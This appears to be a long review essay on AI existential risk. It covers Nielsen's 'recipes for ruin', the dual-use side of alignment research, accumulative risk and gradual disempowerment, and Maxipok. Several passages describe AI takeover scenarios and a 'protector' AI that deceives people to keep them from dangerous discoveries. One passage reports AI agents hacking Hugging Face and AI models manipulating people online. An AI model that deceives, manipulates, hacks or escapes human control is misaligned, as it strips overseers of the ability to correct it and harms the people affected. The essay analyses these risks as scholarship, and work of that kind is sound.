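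Many more people want to dominate others than want to end the world. Nielsen points to colonial powers that destroyed indigenous populations, often out of indifference rather than malice. Competition for such dominance could lead states and companies to pursue increasingly dangerous capabilities, even if nobody intends a catastrophe.

All this makes it plausible that superintelligence would lead people to discover any black balls sooner, but it does not show that any exist. Nielsen's own term is a "recipe for ruin", meaning something simple and cheap that a small group with ordinary education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage. This is stricter than Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows the fatal technology to be expensive and difficult. In the 2024 essay, Nielsen says that people will probably discover such recipes if current institutions continue, but he admits that he is relying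 on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much undiscovered potential the physical world holds. He also notes that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, nobody needs superintelligence to find it. That may excuse the lack of detail in his argument, but sceptics still have little to examine.

A commenter on Nielsen's essay at the online forum LessWrong argues that no plausible technology other than biotechnology and nanotechnology could become a recipe for ruin. That offers limited reassurance, because a single recipe for ruin would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on the defences that exist when it arrives. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune.

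### Two errors that Nielsen blames on the rogue-AI story

Nielsen thinks that fixation on machines escaping control has misled both sides. Many sceptics are used to technology that people ultimately control, so they reject that story and existential risk along with it. His example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who responded with irritation to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. Nielsen is right that rejecting the story doesn't justify rejecting the risk, but correcting this mistake would not persuade every sceptic. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which sounds more like an objection to worrying too early.

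He thinks believers make a different mistake. They work on alignment to prevent a takeover, but their work helps companies build superintelligence sooner. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano began developing the technique in the mid-2010s, partly out of concern for safety. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped make it one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race.

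*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines how individual alignment techniques can also help people who want to do harm. Companies typically train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but if harmlessness fails, the other two qualities make a model more useful to an attacker. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, can also be used to make it less honest. The risk depends on how much access an attacker has. Anyone who can type to a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires more access, and altering its internal activity requires more still. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives everyone all three options.

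Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. They except robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs and does not help attackers as directly. Nielsen's complaint therefore applies much more to some safety research than to the rest.

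### The postscript on alignment

Many readers thought Nielsen meant that nobody should align AI, which he denies in a June 2025 postscript. He compares alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics should probably strengthen them, but will swim worse if arm strength becomes the only aim. Alignment is likewise a means to making superintelligence safe for humanity, and he thinks people have mistaken it for the goal. He adds that safety depends on a system's environment as well as the system itself, just as safe matches could not have achieved fire safety without changes to buildings.

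Nielsen calls most alignment research "market-supplied safety", because companies need obedient products and will pay for them. He therefore thinks an extra person who cares about safety should do what the market neglects, such as improving governance, campaigning for a slowdown or designing new institutions. He suggests asking whether one's work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere. He doesn't claim to have a complete plan, and he worries that even work outside the companies will increasingly depend on their AI.

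Some simple arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. Let *a* be the chance that a superintelligence is aligned, *m* the chance of catastrophe if it is misaligned, and *u* the chance of catastrophe if it is aligned. The total risk is

(1 − a) × m + a × u.

If nothing else changes, better alignment lowers the risk whenever *m* is greater than *u*. But Nielsen argues that alignment research also speeds up progress, which leaves less time to prepare and so raises *u*. In an invented example, *m* is 90% and *u* is 30%. If alignment has only a 20% chance of success, the total risk is 78%. Research that raises this chance to 50% lowers the risk to 70%, even if it also pushes *u* up to 50%. But if companies already have an 80% chance of success, the risk starts at 42%, and research that raises this chance to 85% while pushing *u* up to 35% increases the risk slightly, to 43%. Nielsen's advice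 therefore makes most sense to someone who expects companies to solve most of the alignment problem anyway.

Benton (2026) does not expect that. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Both he and Nielsen could be right if the market pays for the alignment that makes products pleasant but neglects the alignment research that would prevent a takeover. That research would then pass Nielsen's own test for useful work. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) goes further, urging employees who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. He recalls minimising the dangers of his own research because he wanted to keep doing it, which is the kind of pressure on belief that Nielsen describes.

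### What the argument takes for granted

Much of this depends on the assumption that superintelligence will exist. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions beneath academic arguments about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that discussed uncontrolled or rogue AI. They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates and screened the remaining 188 abstracts. They kept 110 papers for closer reading, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

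They found that many papers treat AI and humans as rivals and take success at games and benchmarks as evidence of general ability. Many define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and some assume that these will simply emerge as algorithms improve. Papers often assign events probabilities and dates that nobody knows how to calculate, which makes guesses look precise. The papers treat AI as an agent whose abilities keep growing, and almost none discuss the chips, data, money and political conditions that AI development depends on.

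Nielsen's argument avoids several of these problems. It doesn't depend on machines being conscious, and he gives no probability of doom. He also writes at length about markets and the power of AI companies. But he takes superintelligence as his starting point and says that doubts about its timing don't change the concern if it eventually arrives. In the 2024 essay he accepts that experiments and slow observation would still hold science back, but he expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks. If he is wrong about the bottlenecks, dangerous knowledge would arrive more slowly and institutions would have longer to respond.

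The review has limits. The researchers relied on the databases' standards to select well-argued papers, then found that critics seemed to publish mostly elsewhere. Their method also left out the essays, books and forum posts that contain much of the debate, including Nielsen's. Because they asked specifically about AI beyond human control, the prominence of that scenario in their results partly reflects the question. They are also careless in attributing views: they name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has likened the concern to an apocalypse cult.

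### Misaligned AI might come first

Someone could accept everything Nielsen says about power and still put alignment first. Misusing a superintelligence requires being able to direct it. If nobody can, it could take over before any dictator or cult gets the chance to use it. This is roughly MIRI's position.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the claim a more cautious defence. They consider the objection that moderate amounts of power serve most goals about as well as extreme amounts, and that fighting humanity would take a lot of resources. They reply that a sufficiently superior system would need few resources to do it, and that more power would keep helping with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, though not with a limited one such as having fun tonight. They add that if aliens able to enslave humanity were on their way, people would be right to worry even without a good theory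 of what the aliens wanted. They think the argument for a takeover deserves to be taken seriously but has not been established.

A commenter on LessWrong raises another problem, which is that rogue AI would not need any new weapon. If machines much like today's robots ran enough of the world's infrastructure, together they could cut people off from basic necessities. Calling this a recipe for ruin is a stretch, because building and deploying the machines would be enormously expensive. Nielsen concedes in the postscript that the first superintelligence will probably be very expensive too, though he expects cheap ones to follow. If so, companies, governments and the superintelligence itself would pose a danger before a small cult did.

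Nielsen claims that control is not fundamental either to whether there is a risk or to how to avert it. Another commenter accepts only the claim about whether there is a risk, and seems to be right. If people can control superintelligence, the main task is for companies and countries to coordinate over its development. If they can't, they would have to agree not to build it, or hope to make it benevolent from the start. Recent events make it harder to set aside the question of whether people can control AI. Benton reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet.

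### Whom would a defending AI obey?

Some of Nielsen's critics think that only an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from all other dangers. One LessWrong commenter argues that the defences built by imperfect human institutions only delay catastrophe, while an aligned superintelligence could offer a stable solution. Another suggests giving AI a principle against developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. This commenter reasons that people foresaw the danger of nuclear chain reactions before anyone achieved one, so a superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers too.

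Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), a blog post replying to Nielsen, discusses what living with such a protector would be like. Humans disagree about values, so a system aligned with one faction might persecute another. A system that somehow served everyone's welfare would have good reason to hide dangerous discoveries, and perhaps to deceive people to keep them from making those discoveries themselves. It might let them believe they were in charge. People would be safe and possibly happy, but something like pets. By Bostrom's definition, this could still count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently closed off most of what humanity might have become. A commenter on LessWrong proposes a milder protector that preserves existing institutions and steps in only to prevent existential or near-existential disasters. That seems more attractive, though someone would still have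 to decide which disasters qualify.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful in theory, because aligning a system with everyone whose interests matter would leave no outsiders for it to harm. In practice, other people could retrain it to serve narrower ends. A system that resisted all such attempts would be safer from misuse, but its makers might also be unable to correct it if they had given it the wrong goals.

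Nielsen also argues that several parties will build superintelligences, and their aims will conflict, unless one organisation achieves totalitarian dominance. His colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that if a single dominant system is coming, aligning it is the goal after all. Nielsen answers that alignment is still only part of the goal and that plenty of people will work on it anyway. He also thinks alignment research has probably brought a single dominant system closer in time while making it less likely overall, and he calls the issue complicated.

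### Institutions have adapted before

Nielsen considers humanity's record of managing dangerous technologies the best reply to his argument. Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer and a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For every failure like leaded petrol, he says, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems institutions largely overcame. People also developed the rule of law and the separation of powers, though someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected only ruin. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann found hope in the same record, writing that humanity had come through similar tests before.

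Fire shows that adaptation can work well but is expensive. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause billions of dollars of damage, yet cities survive because societies have spent thousands of years learning to build and organise against it. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

Nielsen answers that superintelligence may not allow that much time. Experts can badly misjudge a new technology. He recalls that a 1954 American bomb test yielded two and a half times what the weapon's designers expected. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a complete failure. People would see a run of successes whether they had been wise or lucky. The record does show that institutions can handle problems that arrive gradually and leave survivors who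 can learn from them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that governance measures such as slowing races between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm would plausibly reduce both takeover and misuse. This gives governance a clear advantage over purely technical work. Publishing a model's weights is one exception, because it helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely but also helps attackers.

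So far the evidence that institutions are keeping pace is weak. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about that year's International AI Safety Report, says that efforts to reduce the risks are falling behind the technology. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the speed of progress across the industry. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

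## Catastrophes that build up slowly or from several causes

Nielsen's recipes for ruin and the standard story of lost control both include a moment when someone or something uses overwhelming power. AI might also destroy civilisation through many smaller harms, none of which would be an existential risk by itself. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) defends this possibility in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where she calls it accumulative risk and distinguishes it from decisive risk.

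### Erosion before a shock

A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh considers this the conventional picture and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of lesser ones. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

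Kasirzadeh explains the mechanism with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a connected system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a mistaken trade or a failed power station, begins in one part of the system and spreads to whatever depends on that part. Feedback can make it larger, as when automated traders react to one another's sales. Past a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence disturbs everything at once, whereas in the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb some part of the economy, politics or the military, and their effects combine. For example, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Trust falls, which leaves the country less able to deal with an unrelated financial crisis.

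The argument requires damage that outpaces repair for years, not just widespread damage. As a toy model, suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10. Harms from AI reduce this capacity by 1 each year, while repairs and reforms restore 0.5. After 12 years the society can absorb only a shock of size 4, so a shock of size 5, which it would once have survived, destroys it. If repairs restored 1 a year, the capacity would never fall, however long the harms continued.

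Kasirzadeh's worked example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Hospitals and communications fail. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger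 wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The story makes it plausible that harms people usually study separately could worsen one another, but it is less convincing about the collapse. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could topple a weakened society, but her example is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Past civilisations have also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains how a crisis could spread everywhere, but not why nobody would rebuild afterwards.

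She also considers the objection that these interacting causes are too complex to predict. She answers that complexity is a reason to watch for thresholds and early warning signs, and recommends studying them with computer simulations. She leaves open where the thresholds are, so for now nobody can say how close the world is to one.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change separates risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is what could cause the harm, such as the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Vulnerability is what makes people susceptible to it, such as waterworks that stop when the power grid fails. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard could reach people, here the number who depend on that grid. The panel also includes responses, because a bad response can make things worse.

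Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that cuts off power for a month. The grid serves 100 million people, and 5% of them would die without clean water and medical care. The expected number of deaths is

0.10 × 100,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000.

Someone working from a list of hazards would try to prevent the attack. Halving its probability would save 250,000 lives in expectation. Backup generators at waterworks and hospitals would save 400,000 if they cut the death rate from 5% to 1%. They would also help if a solar storm or an ordinary equipment failure caused the blackout, so nobody has to predict the cause. These numbers are invented, and the three factors are rarely so easy to separate. The volcano researcher Lara Mani has applied similar reasoning to eruptions, looking for places where even a small one could disrupt trade or communications worldwide.

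In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complain that the study of existential risk has neglected methods of this kind from other fields and sorted dangers into arbitrary categories. Separate categories make it hard to see how dangers interact. For example, if a pandemic spread through international trade, governments might restrict trade to slow it. Food shipments would stop, and a poor harvest caused by climate change could turn the shortage into famine. It makes little sense to call the virus, the trade restrictions or climate change the real risk, because far fewer people would have died if any one of them had been absent.

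Ord has argued that a single catastrophe is more likely than two or more at once. That is true of independent events, since two catastrophes with a 1% chance each have only a 0.01% chance of both happening. But if the first gives the second a 50% chance of happening, the probability of both is 0.5%, fifty times as high. Researchers who study climate change as a source of systemic risk worry about this kind of dependence, in which one source of stress causes several systems to fail together.

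Studying interactions doesn't always show what to do. Nearly everything affects everything else a little, so researchers still have to decide which connections matter. There also isn't always a safe option. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, for instance, might reduce the dangers of climate change but would introduce others. Reducing vulnerability also works best against hazards that don't adapt, such as solar storms. A hostile superintelligence might look for the weaknesses that remain, such as a hospital without a generator.

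### Losing influence without a shock

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. If AI removes the need for people, they argue, deliberate steering will weaken too.

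Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most people earn the money they spend by working. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, they lose that income and much of their influence over what businesses produce. A firm that insists on human oversight loses customers to one that doesn't. The early signs could be misleading, because in a simplified model that the paper includes, wages rise during the first years of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

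Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human followers to spread. A belief system that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage any ideology could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a destructive ideology going even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated forces could neglect most of its population and still put down a revolt.

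Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence these systems have on one another can spread harm as well as limit it. Voters can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy for harm in one system can also give another system more power over people. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people no longer need employers, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If it restricts harmful AI content, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more control over the government would help only if AI had not already changed what they wanted.

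Any of this can happen even if every AI system does its assigned job. A manager replaces staff to cut costs, a general automates to keep up with a rival, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion. Aligning each system with its user would not stop the process, because the users' own incentives drive it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in government. Human culture might resemble Indigenous cultures in North America, which flourish in some ways but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

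### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that competition could disempower most people but doubts that it would disempower everyone. If wages disappear, income will go to the people who own capital. They can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax what those systems earn. These owners would also influence which culture succeeds, because they would be the consumers with money. The few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies have strong reasons to keep control, and if alignment works, they will have honest AI advisers to warn them when they are losing it. The more likely result is that a small group holds almost all the power. This could still be an existential catastrophe, but it would call for different precautions.

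Davidson guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that wealth and office don't guarantee real power. Kulveit noted that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. Property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and people who live off investments depend on those rights more than people who can work. Another participant compared a worker who loses her savings with a pensioner who loses his pension. Consumers' preferences come largely from their culture, so whoever produces the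 culture influences what they buy.

The example of the king may support the opposite conclusion. A commenter pointed out that English monarchs did not lose power too gradually for anyone to notice. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was overthrown in a revolution, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with those precedents in mind. If AI systems gained control in a similar way, it would look more like the usual story of a takeover.

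One of Kulveit's co-authors offered a better reason to think that leaders might lose power too. A leader might knowingly accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a century, after which his AI takes over his domain. Each leader who accepts gains a short-term advantage, which puts pressure on the rest to accept too. This could happen without anyone being deceived, but only if leaders care little about the distant future. Davidson expects people who can look forward to very long lives to be more careful.

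Davidson also argues that a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help. But votes, strikes and protests are among the main ways to respond, and the process weakens all of them. Waiting is reasonable only if people notice the decline while these methods still work. Davidson did write a version of the story that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Customers prefer the systems that flatter them and treat warnings as attacks on their own status.

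Other critics object that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe feedback that worsens the process but omit feedback that slows it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. A uniform worldwide decline is also unlikely, because Europe's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each alter how AI spreads.

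In the toy model, this means that repair could speed up as the damage becomes obvious. Both accounts have a serious gap here, though Jedlička overstates it a little. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt but expect automated security forces to prevent it. Resistance can also fail, as it did for the machine-breakers. It makes a smooth decline less likely, but the conflict itself might be dangerous.

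Some people doubt that losing power would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost much of its influence through industrialisation, and few people regret that. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions a related challenge from Nyholm, who questions whether having control is always good and losing it always bad. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are wiser and better motivated than people. The comparison with the aristocracy shows that losing influence isn't automatically a catastrophe, but it is only partly reassuring, because the aristocrats lost their privileges in societies that still needed human labour, and they could live as ordinary citizens.

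### When slow loss becomes existential

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often treat as the same. Extinction means that no humans are alive. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, even if people live comfortably.

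Evidence of severe harm is not by itself evidence for any of the three. People live in many places and under different conditions, so a war or financial crash that devastates most countries may leave others able to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each step, including the claim that recovery would fail. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't include an argument for that last step. Kulveit's scenario has a related gap, because delegating decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they can replace the systems or reform the institutions that use them.

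Slow losses also pose a puzzle for definitions based on events. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than some large fraction α of the future's expected value. Suppose that each year of growing dependence on AI destroys 3% of the remaining value. No single year comes close to qualifying, but after *n* years only 0.97ⁿ of the original value is left. The whole process therefore qualifies after 23 years if α is 50%, and after 76 years if α is 90%. The obvious solution is to count the process as one long event, but this abandons Ord's requirement of a single decisive moment.

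The loss must also be permanent, so the crucial date is when reversal stops being realistic (the beginning of lock-in). People may not notice that date when it passes. For example, a government might hand its army to AI systems in year 10 and discover in year 60 that it cannot regain control. Lock-in could have begun in year 10, when life still seemed normal, or as late as year 50, if officials could have reclaimed the army until then but never tried.

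An accumulative catastrophe can depend on both the event that triggers it and the damage that came before. Kasirzadeh's definition includes a trigger, which makes it easy to attribute every such catastrophe to one decisive event. But the cyberattack in her example looks like an ordinary hazard striking a society that earlier harms have made vulnerable. Her society of 2040 might have struggled on or recovered without the attack, and it might have survived the attack without the decades of damage. Someone who studied only the attack would therefore miss half the explanation and many of the possible remedies.

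Gradual disempowerment may have no trigger, so Kasirzadeh's definition, taken strictly, excludes it. People often treat the two ideas as one, however. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe, but its example has no such event. In the example, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. Better defences against cyberattacks could prevent the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little for people whose work is no longer needed.

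The term "accumulative AI risk" has since broadened, and can now mean either a route to the end of civilisation or a bad habit that a chatbot encourages. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's idea to argue that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could lead to catastrophe. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply the term to chatbots that repeatedly reassure a user until other views become harder to consider. They contrast this with existential risk, but accept that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe.

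Both uses are legitimate, but concern about one doesn't automatically justify concern about the other. Almost any social problem weakens society a little, so a category that included all of them would be impossible to test. To show that a particular harm could contribute to existential catastrophe, someone would have to explain which capacity it erodes, how quickly people can restore that capacity, and why they might eventually be unable to.

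Some of this can be measured, but the obvious measures can be ambiguous. If labour's share of income fell sharply, Kulveit could take this as a sign that people were losing influence, but Davidson could reply that the money had gone to human shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision.

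## Is the long-term future either very good or nearly worthless?

Gradual disempowerment could leave people anywhere between extinction and a comfortable life with little say over the future. Anyone who follows Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, has to class each of these outcomes as either a catastrophe or not. They then give equal weight to any two outcomes that avoid catastrophe, even if one is only half as good as the other.

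The rule grew out of an argument about speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom pointed out that the accessible universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in settling it loses a great many of them. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because whether humanity settles the universe matters far more than when. If the universe's resources would last a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of them, so raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point is worth as much as settling ten million years sooner.

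That comparison leaves out other "trajectory changes", which Beckstead (2013) describes in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* as lasting changes to how the future unfolds. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the most extreme kind. The American constitution is a more modest example, because the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and it is now hard to change. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb made less of a lasting difference, since someone else would soon have invented it. Beckstead accepts that extinction is a bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but argues that the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, since that also depends on how much progress people can make and how many are already trying.

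Bostrom replied in an e-mail that Beckstead published with the essay. He noted that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so his rule covers many trajectory changes. But he conceded that if plausible futures vary continuously in value, existential risk becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices". He added that extinction is fairly all-or-nothing, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would get ever closer to the best possible course.

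### A small risk against a small loss

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into two parts:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

x is the action, and b is a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letter after P or K shows whether the person takes x or b. ΔEV is the gain in expected value over the baseline, counting a future after a catastrophe as worth nothing. The first term, existential impact, is the value gained by making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the value gained by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only existential impact.

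MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, with a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk. It would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government is worth 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

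ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Someone following Maxipok would support the government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that the rule can fail, but not how often.

The rule would be safe if a permanent 5% loss could not happen. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that would exclude such a loss. Under Dichotomy, the value that human-originating life adds to the universe almost certainly falls into one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high, whatever anyone does. People could then improve the future only by making the upper cluster more likely.

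They say that Dichotomy supports Maxipok if people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. They call these assumptions fairly innocuous, but the second can fail even when futures seem to fall into two clusters. Suppose every surviving future is worth between 90% and 100% of the best one. The world government's 5% loss then fits inside the upper cluster and still outweighs the one-point reduction in extinction risk. For Maxipok to be reliable in this case, the upper cluster could be no more than about one percentage point wide.

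### Would surviving societies converge?

One defence of Dichotomy develops Bostrom's remark about the optimal track. Perhaps any society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would keep improving until it reached 90%, just as an object passing a planet falls into orbit, crashes or escapes rather than staying suspended partway.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect something like this in an earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*. A great future requires many correct decisions, too many to get right by luck. Suppose there are ten, and a mistake in any one loses most of the value. A civilisation with a 50% chance of getting each decision right would get all ten right about 0.1% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would do so about 90% of the time. Most great futures would therefore be ones in which some reliable process makes the decisions, and they would all be about equally good.

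Even so, Cotton-Barratt does not think avoiding catastrophe is enough. In the same example, raising reliability from 90% to 95% would raise the chance of a great future from 35% to 60%, though people might not notice that a disaster had been averted. He proposes a second target, "good reflective governance", which means institutions and values good enough to keep correcting themselves. He doesn't think anyone can specify it yet, and he warns that a thoughtful dictatorship could be just as stable but miss what is valuable. For now, he recommends encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation.

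Dictatorship is also the main counterexample in *Beyond Existential Risk*. An immortal ruler with total power might discover what is morally best and not care. A ruler who suspected that moral arguments would change his aims could avoid hearing them. Without a dictator, people might still follow a mistaken ideology or be constrained by earlier decisions. Cultural evolution could push societies in one direction, but future people would probably understand that pressure and could cooperate to resist it.

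Another argument for convergence relies on wealth. People get less and less out of spending on themselves, whereas their satisfaction from doing good may keep growing in proportion to what they spend. MacAskill and Assadi write a person's total satisfaction as U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself, y is spending on moral goals, f flattens out and g is roughly a straight line. For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be 0.001y. Another dollar spent on oneself then adds about 1/x, which falls to 0.001, the value of a dollar spent on moral goals, once x reaches $1,000. Someone with $2,000 would therefore give half to moral goals, and someone with $1 million would give 99.9%. In an extremely rich future, even people with weak moral motives would spend nearly all their money on moral goals.

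This shows only that the money would go to whatever people never get enough of. Some might want to live as long as possible or collect as many star systems as they can. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive. One such person would be satisfied after overtaking everyone else, but many would keep trying to outdo each other and never stop. Those who did spend on moral goals could be wrong about morality and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

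### A ceiling on value

Perhaps a near-best future is simply easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion very happy people at any one time, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Most people would say it has achieved a large share of everything worth having. That would make sense if value has an upper bound. In a bounded version of utilitarianism,

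V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where V is the value of an outcome, v₁ to vₙ are the wellbeing of each individual, and f is a function that always rises but never passes some limit. One candidate is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs steeply at first and flattens out just below 1. If the utopia's total wellbeing is 2 on some scale, its value is about 0.96, and a society ten times as large could add less than 0.04. Nearly all reasonably good futures would then be worth about the same.

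MacAskill is drawn to this view. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that Toby Tremlett hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considered whether to give up a utopia confined to the solar system for a gamble. The gamble has a 1 in 10²² chance of producing an ideal society around all of the roughly 10²² reachable stars, and otherwise leads to near-term extinction. A classical utilitarian should accept it if the ideal society is more than 10²² times as good as the utopia. MacAskill called that "wild", though he thinks views on which extra happiness counts for less and less are also deeply problematic.

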